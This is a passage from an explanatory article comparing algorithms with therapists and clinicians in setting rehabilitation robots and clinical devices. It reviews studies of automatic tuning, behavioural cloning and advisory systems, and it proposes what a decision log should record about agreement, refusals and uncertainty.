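- If it is below a lower bound, reduce the assistance by 10 points.
- If it is between the two, change nothing.

In an invented example, a patient should bend the knee to 60 degrees when swinging the leg forward, and the bounds on the error are 3 and 6 degrees. The patient reaches only 52 degrees on average, an error of 8, so assistance for that part of the step rises from 30 to 40 per cent. Over the next three steps the error is 5, which is within the bounds, so assistance stays at 40 per cent. Later the patient improves and the error falls to 2, so assistance returns to 30 per cent. This resembles the two-threshold rule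 for brain stimulators, except that this algorithm reduces assistance to make the patient work, even when the movement is going well.

An equal step in assistance adds more stiffness at higher levels, because the stiffness of the robot's spring is proportional to the square of the assistance level. Going from 30 to 40 per cent assistance raises the stiffness from 9 to 16 per cent of its maximum, while going from 90 to 100 per cent raises it from 81 to 100 per cent.

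For some parts of the walk, the algorithm counts a deviation from the reference pattern as an error in one direction only. It accepts more knee bend than the pattern has because this lifts the foot higher and makes a trip less likely.

Ten people tried both methods. Six had had a stroke and four had a partial spinal cord injury, all at least six months earlier. The same experienced therapist set the robot for everyone. The researchers told him to choose the levels he would use in training and let him take as long as he wanted.

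The algorithm reached stable settings after an average of 110 seconds, compared with 279 seconds for the therapist. The comparison somewhat favored the algorithm, because the automatic trial lasted only three minutes, which capped its time at 180 seconds. Still, a difference of two or three minutes matters to a patient who can walk for only ten minutes.

The therapist usually gave more help than the algorithm, with a higher setting in 44 of 60 cases on the more impaired leg. Even so, the largest departures from the reference pattern, up to 20 degrees, occurred with his settings. For each patient, he adjusted at most four parts of the walk separately and set the rest together. The large errors were in the parts he set together.

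This doesn't mean the algorithm is better at therapy, because Fricke and colleagues judged both methods by the errors that the algorithm corrects. The therapist mainly watched how the patient walked, and may have accepted some errors because they came from a useful way of compensating for a weak muscle.

The therapist gave the two most impaired patients at least 50 per cent assistance on every part of the walk, while the algorithm gave them no more than 40 per cent. Fricke and colleagues suspect that the therapist overestimated what these patients needed because their impairments were so severe, or that he wanted to be safe. But the algorithm's measure of error didn't include fatigue, and one of the two patients became exhausted at its settings and had to stop after two of the planned three minutes.

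The patients had no clear preference. On a five-point scale, they rated comfort slightly higher with the algorithm (4.0 against 3.7) and the amount of help slightly higher with the therapist (4.5 against 4.1). The therapist was satisfied with his own settings for only four of the ten patients, and he said it was often hard to see what effect a change had.

Nobody tested whether either method improved recovery. Fricke and colleagues count the lower assistance as an advantage partly because of an earlier four-week trial in people who had recently had a stroke. Those whose assistance fell gradually from 100 to 60 per cent improved more in balance and walking independence than those who stayed at 100 per cent. This result supports reducing assistance over time, but it doesn't show that this algorithm reduces it by the right amount.

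Fricke and colleagues also propose three ways to combine the two methods:

- The algorithm recommends settings and the therapist decides. This is an advisory system, and it would be slower than the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm adjusts everything, but the therapist can take over any part of the walk.
- The therapist chooses a range for each part, such as 0 to 30 per cent, and the algorithm adjusts within it.

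Letting the therapist take over individual parts seems to suit this therapist, who cared about a few parts and left the rest alone. Ranges would add some protection. If he had set a minimum of 50 per cent for the patient who became exhausted, the algorithm could not have gone below it. Nobody has yet compared the three.

### Teaching software to copy therapists

Engineers wrote the LOPES II rule. Software can instead learn from examples of what therapists do, a method called behavioural cloning. In *Behavioral Cloning of Physiotherapists in Adapting Robot Control Parameter*, Molle, Tamantini and colleagues (2026) tried this with ten people recovering from shoulder surgery, each treated by a different physiotherapist.

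The patients held the end of a robot arm and moved it to nine targets, in nine rounds. The robot kept the hand near the path with one of three levels of stiffness. The spring example above used the highest and lowest levels. After each round except the last, the therapist chose whether to raise, keep or lower the assistance.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict these choices from 11 measurements, including the force between patient and robot, the distance from the path, heart rate, breathing rate, sweating and the current level of assistance. They trained the network on nine patients, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every patient.

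For comparison, they used a simple performance rule based on power, which combines the force and speed of the movement. The rule lowered the assistance if average power rose by more than 10 per cent from one round to the next, and raised it if average power fell by more than 10 per cent.

The network's choices had an average correlation of 0.56 with the therapists' choices, where 1 would be a perfect match in the pattern of ups and downs and 0 would be no relationship. The rule hardly followed the therapists, with a correlation of -0.12, and the difference between the network and the rule was statistically significant.

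Molle and colleagues also used the F1 score, which balances two kinds of mistake. If therapists raised the assistance ten times, and a model proposed raising it eight times, six of them when the therapists did, its precision is six out of eight, or 0.75, because two of its proposals were wrong. Its recall is six out of ten, or 0.6, because it missed four. The F1 score is twice the product of these numbers divided by their sum, or 0.67. The score is useful when one choice is much more common than the others, because a model that always proposed "keep" would be useless but could still agree with therapists most of the time.

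The network's F1 score was on average 15.4 percentage points higher than the rule's, but the gain was not significant (p = 0.08). It varied widely between patients, and for some the network did no better than the rule. The F1 and correlation results are compatible because correlation gives partial credit. If the therapist raises the assistance, a model that keeps it the same is closer than one that lowers it, but the F1 score treats both as misses. In the one session that Molle and colleagues show in detail, the network matched five of the therapist's eight decisions and the rule matched three.

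The dataset contains 1,436 observations, but the therapists made only about 80 decisions, eight per patient, so the evidence is weaker than the dataset's size suggests. The network also had an advantage over the rule that has little to do with clinical judgement. Its inputs included the current level of assistance, which the rule did not use, and a therapist can't raise assistance that is already at the highest level.

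The network never controlled the robot, either. The researchers scaled each patient's measurements using that patient's own data, and a robot in the middle of a session would not yet have all of that data. Copying therapists' decisions also has a well-known problem. If the software makes a poor choice, the patient responds to it, and the next decision may involve a situation that no therapist in the training data would have allowed.

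### What copying can achieve when therapists differ

If two therapists watching the same shoulder patient would make the same choice seven times out of ten, a model that matched a new therapist equally often would be doing as well as a colleague, and it would be unreasonable to expect much more. Molle and colleagues can't tell whether their network is close to the level of agreement between therapists, because no two therapists judged the same patient. The pilot of the reaching robot couldn't show this either, because it had only one therapist.

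Combining different therapists' choices can also produce a setting that none of them would use. For example, one therapist might set the Lokomat's assistance at 140 to build strength, and another might set it at 60 to encourage exploration. Software that learned the average would set it at 100, which might suit neither purpose. The software would do better if it were given the goal of each session, so that it could learn the two approaches separately.

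Software trained to copy therapists' choices will also reproduce their habits. If the therapist in the LOPES II study did give severely impaired patients too much help, a model trained on his choices would do the same, yet it would look accurate by any measure of agreement with him. To find out which choices work, researchers need to know how patients fared afterwards.

The model may also lack information that the therapists used. An earlier study of eight orthopaedic patients, *Exploring Priority Parameters in Physiotherapist Decision Models for Tailoring Robot-Aided Rehabilitation* (Molle et al., 2025), found that therapists' choices were related to how much pain and exertion the patients reported, as well as to sensor readings. Therapists can ask patients about pain, but the neural network received no pain ratings, though it might pick up pain indirectly through heart rate or sweating.

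Copying experts' choices could still be worthwhile where no expert is available. Osaka Metropolitan University's press release *Robot rehabilitation can offer optimal post-stroke treatment* describes a 2024 study of the ReoGo-J, a robot for retraining the arm after a stroke. The team analysed which exercise programmes medical staff had chosen for patients with different degrees of paralysis, then built a system that recommends a programme from the result of a simple test. Takashi Takebayashi, who led the work, expects that staff with no experience of robots could use the system to provide suitable treatment.

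This advisory system makes one recommendation for a programme, so approving it takes little time. But "optimal" here seems to mean closest to what staff chose before. According to its title, the study is cross-sectional, meaning it looked at patients at one point in time, so it can't show whether those choices led to better recovery. The robot's supplier, Teijin Pharma, funded the work, and Takebayashi has received personal fees from the company.

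*Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the therapist corrects only the parts of a movement that need it. The patient holds one robot arm, and the therapist holds another that repeats the patient's movement. When the therapist pushes hard enough, the system treats the push as a correction and bends that part of the target path for the next attempt. Elsewhere, the path follows the patient's own way of moving. The system then learns to make similar corrections itself. In tests on two tasks, it needed less corrective force and produced smoother movement than two other methods. The therapist's corrections are easier to interpret than a choice of stiffness because they show where in the movement she thought the patient needed help.

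### Letting the device search for settings

A device can also try different settings and keep those that score best, without copying anyone's choices. Engineers call this "human-in-the-loop optimisation". Unlike most of the medical literature, they use "human in the loop" to mean the person wearing the device, whose movements provide the score. Nobody has to approve each change.

Christou, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training*, tested software that adjusts a motorised leg frame, or exoskeleton, on six healthy people. The walkers tried to follow a target pattern on a screen while the software changed the stiffness at the hip and knee every minute. It gave better scores to settings with less effort by the robot, smaller errors by the walker and lower stiffness. After every seven settings, it moved its search towards those that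 had scored best. Each person tried 70 settings over two days.

The search generally settled on different values for different people, usually with a stiffer knee than hip. But in test walks at the end of each day, these personal settings did no better than the standard stiffness the researchers had started with. The walkers improved from the first day to the second, whichever setting they used.

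Christou and colleagues think changes in the participants hid any benefit. A person who is still learning or getting tired scores differently on the same setting an hour later, so the software can't easily separate the effect of the setting from changes in the person. The standard stiffness may also have been good enough. Patients could benefit more than healthy people, who need little help, but they tire faster and move less predictably, which would make a good setting harder to find.

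Automatic tuning has worked more quickly on an artificial knee. A powered knee bends and straightens with a motor, and a specialist usually adjusts it by watching the person walk, which can take hours. For one powered leg, specialists took up to five hours to adjust 24 settings for each user.

*Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adjusts four settings on Össur's Power Knee. Two of the researchers work for Össur. The software first learned how each setting affects the knee from 150 random adjustments made while one person walked on a treadmill. It then tuned the knee for three other people on a five-metre walkway, making one adjustment every six strides. None of them had lost a leg, so they wore an adapter that let them walk on the artificial knee.

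The software brought four knee angles close to their target values in all four trials, after 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. One participant stumbled early in both his trials, but nobody fell. Liu and colleagues envisage that, in the clinic, a clinician would choose the target angles and the software would find the settings. Spinal cord stimulation already uses this division of work between clinician and device.

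Reaching a target is a more sensible goal for an artificial knee than for a training robot, because the user keeps the knee. But someone still has to choose a good target. One participant also tried a second set of target angles, with less knee bend as the leg swings forward. The software reached 49.5 degrees against a target of 50, yet his steps became more variable. Liu and colleagues suggest he may have felt that his toes were too close to the ground. They define success as reaching the target angles and do not claim that the users preferred the result or benefited from it.

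### A better movement today and a better recovery

In therapy, the gap between the measurement and the goal is even wider, as a study of an arm exoskeleton shows. Falkowski (2026), in *Intelligent Robot-Aided, Task-Oriented Physiotherapy Method for Upper Limb Rehabilitation*, tested software that takes account of the patient's task by comparing a new exercise with everyday activities it already recognizes. The software gives more help when it detects a mistake, such as moving the wrong joint to complete the action. In a single session, 34 adults with various conditions practised six activities, including answering a phone and pouring a drink. They did each activity with this software, with the exoskeleton on a fixed setting, and with a physiotherapist.

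Falkowski compared how hard eight muscles worked in each activity with the adaptive software and with the fixed setting, making 48 comparisons. Forty-two showed no significant difference. Muscles worked significantly harder with the adaptive software in five comparisons and less hard in one. Falkowski did not correct for the number of tests, and roughly five differences would be likely by chance. When he combined all the data, muscle activity was about 6 per cent higher with the adaptive software. That difference was statistically significant, but the analysis counted every repetition as a separate observation, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

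The muscles seem to have worked about equally hard with the robot and with the physiotherapist, although total muscle activity was three times as high with the robot. The total adds up activity over time, and the movements took much longer with the robot. The muscles were active for an average of 3.4 seconds with the robot and 1.1 seconds with the physiotherapist. Dividing total activity by active time gives about 31 units per second with the robot and 33 with the physiotherapist.

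Physiotherapists often move a joint close to the point of pain to increase its range, which the exoskeleton does not do. Falkowski considers this technique too risky for a robot with little supervision, because it might react too slowly when the patient is in pain. He acknowledges that progress with the robot could therefore be slower, and that only longer studies can show whether extra practice makes up for it.

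Few such studies exist. Song, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Prediction and Management of Stroke Rehabilitation*, reviewed 108 publications and found that most of the evidence comes from early exploratory studies or from models that researchers tested only on their own data. They warn against assuming that a more precise device gives better results, or that short-term improvement at a task shows that the brain has reorganised.

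Researchers disagree about whether walking robots help at all. Hasson and colleagues cite a 2020 clinical guideline that advised against the robotic treadmill training then in use for stroke, spinal cord injury and brain injury. Fricke and colleagues cite reviews which found that such training makes people more likely to walk independently after a stroke, especially in the early stages and when they are severely impaired. The robots' settings could explain some of the disagreement, but van Dellen and colleagues note that trials usually don't report them. A trial in which every patient received full assistance and a trial in which therapists reduced it week by week would both appear in a review as "robot-assisted training".

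To find out whether an algorithm sets a robot better than a therapist does, researchers would need to train patients with each method for several weeks, record the settings, and then test the patients without the robot. For walking, they could measure how far and how independently patients walk on ordinary ground when training ends and again some months later. The method that looks worse during training could be better, because patients who get less help may stray further from the target path and stumble more often in the first week but still walk better at the end.

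## Recording agreement, disagreement and uncertainty

To judge whether an algorithm chooses a robot's settings well, researchers need a record of what it proposed, what the therapist chose and how the patient responded. Kan and colleagues recorded some of this in their pilot of the Toronto reaching robot. Over six one-hour sessions, one therapist judged 1,154 of the software's decisions about one patient and agreed with about 65 per cent of them. The therapist usually agreed with some types of decision and often disagreed with others, and the overall percentage depends heavily on how the team counted.

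### How the software decided

The software uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for making a series of decisions when some relevant facts are hidden. Here the hidden facts are the patient's fatigue, reach at each resistance level and rate of improvement. The software keeps a set of probabilities for each.

The software also calculates the "stretch" of each possible exercise, Kan and colleagues' term for how far it goes beyond what the patient can already do. The software counts the targets the patient has yet to master on the way to that exercise, at the proposed resistance and at any lower one. Suppose a patient can reach all three targets with no resistance, the first two at minimum resistance and none at maximum. The nearest target at maximum resistance then has a stretch of 2, one for that target and one for the third target at minimum resistance.

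In an example from Kan and colleagues, a rested patient has a 10 per cent chance of compensating with the trunk or shoulder at a stretch of -1, which is slightly too easy, and a 90 per cent chance at a stretch of 3. An S-shaped curve joins these points, giving a 75 per cent chance at a stretch of 2. Fatigue shifts the curve, making compensation more likely at every stretch. The software therefore raises its estimate of fatigue if a patient twists during an easy exercise.

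The researchers set these curves by hand. They assigned a large reward for reaching the farthest target at maximum resistance, smaller rewards for good performance, and none when the patient was tired or compensating. A computer then took about 14 hours to work out which action to take for each set of probabilities.

In the simulation described at the start, the estimated chance of fatigue rose from 5 to about 20 per cent over the first few reaches. When the simulated patient compensated once, the estimate jumped to about 40 per cent and the software kept the same target. When the patient compensated again, the software stopped the exercise.

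### What the 65 per cent contained

In the pilot, where the therapist's choice always prevailed, Kan and colleagues counted her agreement separately for each part of a decision. She agreed with about 94 per cent of the system's decisions on target distance, 90 per cent of those on resistance, and 43 per cent of those on whether to stop.

The plain average of those three figures is 76 per cent. The overall figure is lower because the therapist made more judgements about stopping than about distance or resistance. There were 636 rounds of exercise. If she judged stopping in every round, but distance and resistance only when the software proposed to carry on, the total of 1,154 judgements leaves 259 each for distance and resistance. Weighting the three figures by these counts gives the overall figure of 65 per cent.

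They would also mean that the software called for a stop in 377 of the 636 rounds. If the therapist never asked for a stop before the software did, she accepted only about 14 of those calls. Kan and colleagues don't publish this breakdown, so it is inferred from their totals, but it fits what they say about the cause. Once the software had estimated that the patient was tired, it called for a stop in every round until the therapist agreed. A single disagreement about when to rest could therefore be counted dozens of times.

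Kan and colleagues put agreement at about 94 per cent when the repeated calls are excluded. They don't make clear whether this figure covers only decisions about stopping or all decisions.

Both counts are useful, because leaving out the repeats shows how often the therapist and the software differed on a new question, and including them shows how often the software would have interrupted her. But a figure of 94 per cent alone would hide her main complaint, that the software tried to stop the exercise too early. A better record would link the repeated calls to the first one and note how long the therapist took to agree, so that anyone could count the calls either way.

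The software also had no way to use a therapist's answer to lower its estimate of fatigue. When an experienced therapist watches a patient and says that the exercise should continue, that is evidence that the patient isn't tired.

### Agreeing on an exercise that was too easy

Agreement on distance and resistance was high because the patient reached the farthest target at maximum resistance in the first session, with good control and posture. The software then kept selecting that setting because it earned the largest reward, and the therapist generally accepted it because she wanted the patient to build strength.

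The patient repeatedly said that the exercise was "too easy" and the robot gave too little resistance. Therapists had tried the robot before the study and thought its resistance levels were high enough for people with moderate impairment, but nobody had adjusted them to this patient. So the therapist and the software agreed on "maximum", but neither could have chosen anything harder. If the record had included the patient's comments, the force in newtons and a note that the setting was at the top of its range, a reviewer could have spotted the problem after one session.

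The therapist sometimes wanted training that the software would never propose. She alternated between strength training and practice at controlling the arm, for which she varied the target and resistance at random, but the software's rewards did not favor variety. She rated the appropriateness of its decisions at 2.8 out of 4 on average, lower than her agreement on distance and resistance would suggest.

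Huq, Kan and colleagues had only one therapist and one patient for *A Decision-Theoretic Approach in the Design of an Adaptive Upper-Limb Stroke Rehabilitation* because ethics approval was delayed. They treat the results as a preliminary demonstration, not as a direct evaluation of whether the system works. They are right to do so, and more decisions from the same two people would not have changed that.

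The procedure had two further weaknesses. The therapist saw the software's choice before giving her own, so she may have agreed to some settings she wouldn't have chosen herself. She also had no way to answer "unsure". If she couldn't tell whether the patient was tiring, she still had to agree or disagree, and her guess counted as much as a confident answer.

### What a decision log should contain

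An eight-field decision log for the robot could avoid most of these problems. The entries below are invented. The last column shows what each field would contain if the robot made the change itself.

| Field | Therapist approves each change | Robot acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Version 2.1 | Version, operating mode and limits in force |
| Inputs | Times, straightness and posture for the last five reaches; all trunk sensors working | The same |
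| Proposal and confidence | Stop; 60% chance that the patient is tired | The change made, with the same probability |
| Clinician's judgement before seeing the proposal | Carry on; fairly sure | The goals and limits the therapist set in advance, and when |
| Response | Reject | Any pause, reversal or change of limits, and whether anyone was watching |
| Reason | No sign of fatigue | What triggered the change, and the reason for any intervention |
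| Setting delivered | Farthest target, 20 newtons | The same, noting any change that a limit cut short |
| Outcome | Next five reaches straight; patient rates tiredness 3 out of 10 | The same, plus time spent at each limit |

The record needs the software version because an update can change the proposals. If agreement rises from 70 to 85 per cent in a month when the manufacturer changed the fatigue estimate, the update may explain the rise, without any change in the therapists. The delivered setting needs its own field because a device can deliver a different value from the one the clinician accepted, as happened with the insulin pumps that gave too much insulin when users held them too high.

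For the response, six options cover most of what can happen:

- Accept. The clinician applies the proposal unchanged.
- Modify. The clinician applies a different amount, and the log keeps both numbers.
- Reject. The clinician decides against the proposal.
- Defer. The clinician wants something first, such as a new blood sample.
- Unsure. The clinician has looked at the proposal and can't tell whether it is right.
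- Not reviewed. Nobody looked at the proposal before it expired.

Research on advice from human specialists shows how much information a log would lose if it offered only "accept" and "reject". *Short communication and clear content of geriatric recommendations matter!* tracked what happened to specialists' recommendations for heart patients aged 85 and over. Hospital teams accepted 56 per cent of the recommendations in full and another 11 per cent in part. They passed 6 per cent on to the patient's general practitioner, and in 4 per cent the patient deteriorated before anyone could act. Physicians or patients explicitly declined only 4 per cent. For the remaining 19 per cent, the researchers couldn't tell what had happened. A log with only two options might have recorded as rejections all 44 per cent that the teams didn't fully accept.

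Doing nothing is especially hard to classify. *Variability in usual care mechanical ventilation* compared doctors' ordinary ventilator changes in children with what a computer protocol would have recommended. The doctors made a similar change 29 per cent of the time, the opposite change 12 per cent, and no change 56 per cent. A doctor who changed nothing may have disagreed, been unsure, or been busy with another patient. The doctors' rate of agreement with the protocol is 29 per cent if "no change" counts as disagreement, but 71 per cent (29 out of 41) if those cases are left out.

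When a clinician modifies a proposal, the size and direction of the change can be more informative than the fact that it was changed. *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* compares insulin recommendations for intensive care patients with what the nurses gave. Nurses overrode 23 of 194 recommendations, lowering the insulin rate in 15 cases and raising it in eight. For one patient, the protocol recommended 6 units an hour for three hours, but the nurse gave 3 units an hour for two. Recording that decision only as an "override" would omit that the nurse agreed the patient needed insulin, halved the rate and planned to check sooner.

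Recording why a clinician rejected advice matters because different reasons call for different remedies. In interviews for *Multi-factorial barriers and facilitators to high adherence to lung-protective ventilation*, staff at a hospital that often departed from computerised ventilation advice said they went back to familiar methods when a patient wasn't improving. One physician said they would not watch a patient languish when they had something that had worked before. A record that showed only "reject" would not distinguish a clinician who had lost faith in the strategy from one who had noticed a typing error in the patient's data. In the first case, more training might help, or evidence might show that the clinicians were right. In the second, someone needs to correct the data.

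The log should also identify the role of the person who responded. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* describes ventilator protocols at Intermountain Healthcare, an American hospital group. A physician orders the protocol, but another clinician, usually a respiratory therapist, decides on each proposed change. The protocols are part of the patient's electronic record, which already holds many of the inputs, so nobody should have to re-enter them.

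Filling in every field of the record by hand would be impossible in many settings. The Toronto sessions averaged 106 rounds an hour, or one every 34 seconds. The device could fill in most of the fields, and the therapist would need to give a reason only when she departed from its proposal. In a random sample of rounds, perhaps one in 20, she could record her own judgement before seeing the proposal.

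The "unsure" option also needs a consequence that everyone knows in advance. On the robot, pressing it might keep the old resistance until the therapist has seen two more reaches. On a ventilator, it might call a second clinician. If pressing "unsure" lets a higher dose go ahead, it has the same effect as accepting.

### Logs for devices that act by themselves

No one responds to most of the changes a device makes on its own. A therapist who lets a change stand may have watched the patient and approved, or may have been out of the room. The log can't show whether she approved, but it can record whether she had the monitoring screen open or had looked at the patient's data that day. Without this record, if a home robot ran unsupervised for a week, the therapist would appear to have agreed with every change it made.

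An automatic ventilator can change its settings every few minutes, and a spinal cord stimulator can adjust every pulse. Nobody will read a record of every change, and a small implant can't store one. The device could instead keep summaries, such as the average setting and the time spent at each limit, and save full detail only for a short period around each alarm, intervention, change of mode or unusually large adjustment.

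The device should also save a few randomly chosen ordinary periods in full. If it keeps details only when something looks wrong, reviewers will never see the cases where it missed a problem. A clinician could then review the inputs from one of these random periods, without seeing what the device did, and record what she would have done. This provides an independent judgement, which devices that require approval get by asking the clinician before making an adjustment.

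### Three people can be unsure in different ways

The Toronto software estimated the probability of fatigue but gave the therapist a definite decision. In one simulation, the estimate rose to about 40 per cent after two failed reaches, and the exercise continued. After a third failed reach and a posture fault, the estimate was about 60 per cent, and the exercise stopped. A therapist who saw those numbers would know that both decisions were close.

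Such numbers are useful only if they are accurate. If the software gives a 40 per cent chance of fatigue on 50 occasions, the patient should be tired on about 20 of them. Checking this requires an independent measure of fatigue, and asking the patient would be a good start. The therapist's answer isn't enough, because she might miss fatigue that the patient can feel. The pilot had no independent measure, so the software may sometimes have been right to call for a rest.

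Clinicians' doubts may have little to do with the software's confidence. *Glucose control in intensive care*, a study of insulin-advice software in two European hospitals, found that nurses overruled 59 of 3,285 recommendations and lowered the dose in 54 of those cases. One of the main reasons was that they felt uneasy about the proposed rate, which is not the same as claiming that the software was wrong. In the STAR-Liege pilot, nurses chose to measure glucose again after two hours in 11 of 16 cases where they could have waited three. Checking sooner is a sensible response to doubt, though the nurses may have had other reasons.

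Clinicians can also differ from one another without any of them being unsure. *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2021) presents software that assesses how well stroke patients perform three arm exercises. Two therapists separately judged the patients' range of movement, smoothness and posture from videos. Their judgements matched with an F1 score of about 0.79, where 1 is complete agreement.

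If one therapist is certain that a patient should rest and another is certain that the patient should continue, software trained on both therapists' judgements might give a 50 per cent chance that rest is right, even though neither therapist is in doubt. They may have different goals, and a better fatigue sensor wouldn't resolve their disagreement. A single "confidence" field would hide the difference between disagreement and doubt, so the log needs separate entries for the software's probability and the clinician's own confidence. For a sample of cases, it also needs a second clinician's judgement, made without seeing the first. Asking the same clinician again some days later, as van Dellen and colleagues did with the Lokomat, shows how much of the difference between clinicians is ordinary inconsistency.

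### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose a clinician and an advisory system each decide 100 times whether to keep or change a setting. The patient is mostly stable, so each chooses "keep" 90 times.

| | Clinician keeps | Clinician changes |
|---|---|---|
| Software keeps | 82 | 8 |
| Software changes | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 of the 100 decisions, only slightly more than the 82 or so expected if each had said "keep" 90 times at random. In that case, they would have agreed on "keep" about 81 times (0.9 × 0.9) and on "change" about once (0.1 × 0.1).

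Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement goes beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the furthest it could go:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The value is low because the clinician agreed with only two of the ten changes the software proposed.

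If both had instead said "keep" 42 times and "change" 42 times, with the same 16 mismatches, agreement would still be 84 per cent, but chance agreement would be only 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.68. *Decision support system to assist mechanical ventilation* describes an early ventilator adviser with 140 rules and reports both a plain success rate and kappa.

Kappa tends to be low when one answer is rare, even if the few mismatches are harmless, so two hospitals with different patients can get different values from the same software. The basic version also counts a small difference in dose the same as a large one, although a weighted version can count near misses as partial agreement. No version shows which answer was right. Researchers should publish the full table of answers along with kappa. For the Toronto robot, the published percentages aren't enough to calculate kappa for distance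 or resistance. Kappa could be low despite agreement of 90 per cent or more, since both parties chose the top setting so often.

### What refusals revealed in early ventilation protocols

Hospitals were keeping detailed records of refusals long before the Toronto study. At LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, a team that included Thomas East and Alan Morris wrote computer protocols to manage the oxygen levels of patients with severe lung failure. The team was running a trial of a new treatment and wanted staff to look after both groups with equal care. The computer gave staff specific instructions, such as raising the oxygen from 50 to 60 per cent, which they could refuse.

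In *Performance of computerized protocols for the management of arterial oxygenation*, Henderson, Crapo and colleagues (1992) reviewed all 21,347 instructions for 80 patients. They recorded whether staff followed each instruction and whether it was "correct", meaning that it matched the team's paper version of the protocol. Two reviewers then looked for the cause of every incorrect instruction and of every case where staff hadn't followed a correct one.

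Staff followed 64 per cent of the computer's instructions for the first eight patients and 92 per cent for the other 72. The researchers think staff became more confident in the computer, but the share of correct instructions also rose, from 72 to 93 per cent, because the team was fixing the software. Recording only the agreement rate would not have distinguished growing confidence from better instructions.

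For 12 of the patients, Henderson and colleagues published the full breakdown:

| | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 2,278 | 59 |
| Incorrect instruction | 82 | 218 |

Of the 277 refusals, 218 (79 per cent) concerned instructions that actually departed from the protocol. Most refusals pointed to a fixable fault, most often out-of-date information. If a nurse changed a ventilator setting but hadn't yet entered it, the computer based its next instruction on the old setting. Staff learned to recognise this, correct the record and ask for a new instruction.

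One wrong entry could cause a string of errors. If a therapist typed a PEEP of 5 when the true value was 25, every instruction would be wrong until someone corrected the entry. Henderson and colleagues counted these "cascade errors" separately. Such errors made up 22 per cent of the incorrect instructions for the later 72 patients. The repeated calls to stop in Toronto also needed to be counted separately, because they too had a single cause.

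When physicians challenged the protocol itself, the whole team discussed the objection and resolved it. This process is slow, but it lets a good objection improve care for every later patient and stops one doctor's habit from becoming a rule.

Staff followed all 493 correct instructions to wait, compared with 97 per cent of correct instructions to increase treatment and 96 per cent of those to reduce it. But staff who never read an instruction to wait will also appear to have followed it, so a system that mostly advises waiting will have a high agreement rate whether or not anyone is paying attention.

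In other settings, most refusals have looked less useful. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, a trial of insulin software, reports 147 major overrides among the 777 patients in the software group. The researchers considered only 14 of them justified, and staff made only two of those 14 to avoid low glucose. Henderson and colleagues instead assessed whether an instruction matched the protocol. Even so, overrides alone do not reliably show where software or staff are wrong.

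### Turning responses into changes

After the Toronto pilot, Kan and colleagues simulated two ways of making the software stop less often, either by raising the penalty it assigned to stopping or by changing its model so that patients tire less easily. Both led to longer runs of exercise. Raising the penalty would make the software continue even when it estimated that the patient was tired, whereas changing the model would lower its estimate of the patient's fatigue. The therapist's refusals can't show which correction is right, but they could have if she had marked each one as "not tired" or "tired, but can continue".

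Lee and colleagues asked therapists for this more specific kind of feedback. Their software combines a machine learning model with simple rules, such as comparing the highest point the wrist reaches with the top of the spine. Five therapists looked at the measurements the software used to assess each patient. They could add a measurement, remove one or change the threshold that separates a good movement from a poor one. They mostly added measurements, about seven per patient.

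With this feedback, the F1 score for matching one therapist's judgements rose from 0.83 (0.84 in the abstract) to 0.91. This is promising because a few specific corrections improved on the original rules. However, the therapists gave feedback on the same patients whose movements the researchers used for scoring, and the screen showed how a correction would affect the software's performance. The improvement might be smaller in those patients' later sessions. A closer match to a therapist also doesn't prove that the software's judgement is better, as with software that imitates therapists' settings.

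*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses clinicians' rejections immediately. Several language models together propose ventilator settings, and fixed safety checks screen the proposal before a clinician sees it. If the clinician rejects it, the system records the reason and the settings at issue, and turns them into constraints on the next proposal. It then redoes only the step that caused the objection. In the case the paper presents, the clinician rejected the first proposal because it wasn't feasible locally and accepted the second.

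When the clinician accepts a proposal, the prototype updates a profile of the clinician's preferences. Its 12 categories include whether the clinician prefers small or larger steps, prioritizes oxygen or lung protection, and tends to wait when data are insufficient. Keeping constraints separate from preferences is sensible, because an instruction such as "Not while the patient is going for a scan" should affect today's proposal without making next month's proposals more cautious.

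Li and colleagues tested the prototype only on past patients' records. Experts reviewed 100 rounds of adjustment and gave the best version an overall rating of 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.89 when it ran without the preference profile. Over 100 rounds with a single clinician, rejections tended to become less frequent. That could save time, but it is weak evidence of better treatment, because software that learns what one person accepts will get fewer rejections even if that person's habits are poor. The clinician could only accept or reject, so the prototype could not record doubt.

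### Answers given after seeing the proposal

Developers often treat a clinician's final choice as the right answer when they retrain software. Li and colleagues' prototype, for example, learns from the settings that clinicians accept. But seeing the software's proposal may change a clinician's choice, in which case the software learns partly from its own suggestions.

Suppose a robot proposes high resistance 100 times. On her own, the therapist would choose high resistance 60 times and low resistance 40 times. Because the proposal is already on the screen, she accepts it in half of those 40 cases. The log contains 80 choices of high resistance and 20 of low. The developers retrain the software on this log, and it learns that high resistance is right 80 per cent of the time, when her own judgement would have put it at 60. The new version proposes high resistance with more confidence. If that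 leads her to accept it more often, the next log will contain even more choices of high resistance. The agreement rate rises throughout, although her view of what patients need hasn't changed.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that software can increase agreement among clinicians. Seven therapists who hadn't labelled the original data judged videos with and without the software's help. Their agreement with one another, measured by F1 score, was 0.66 with video alone, 0.69 when they also saw the software's scores, and 0.71 when they saw the measurements behind the scores. They may have agreed more because the measurements helped them see the movement better, or because the software led them all towards the same answer, and the agreement figures alone can't distinguish these explanations.

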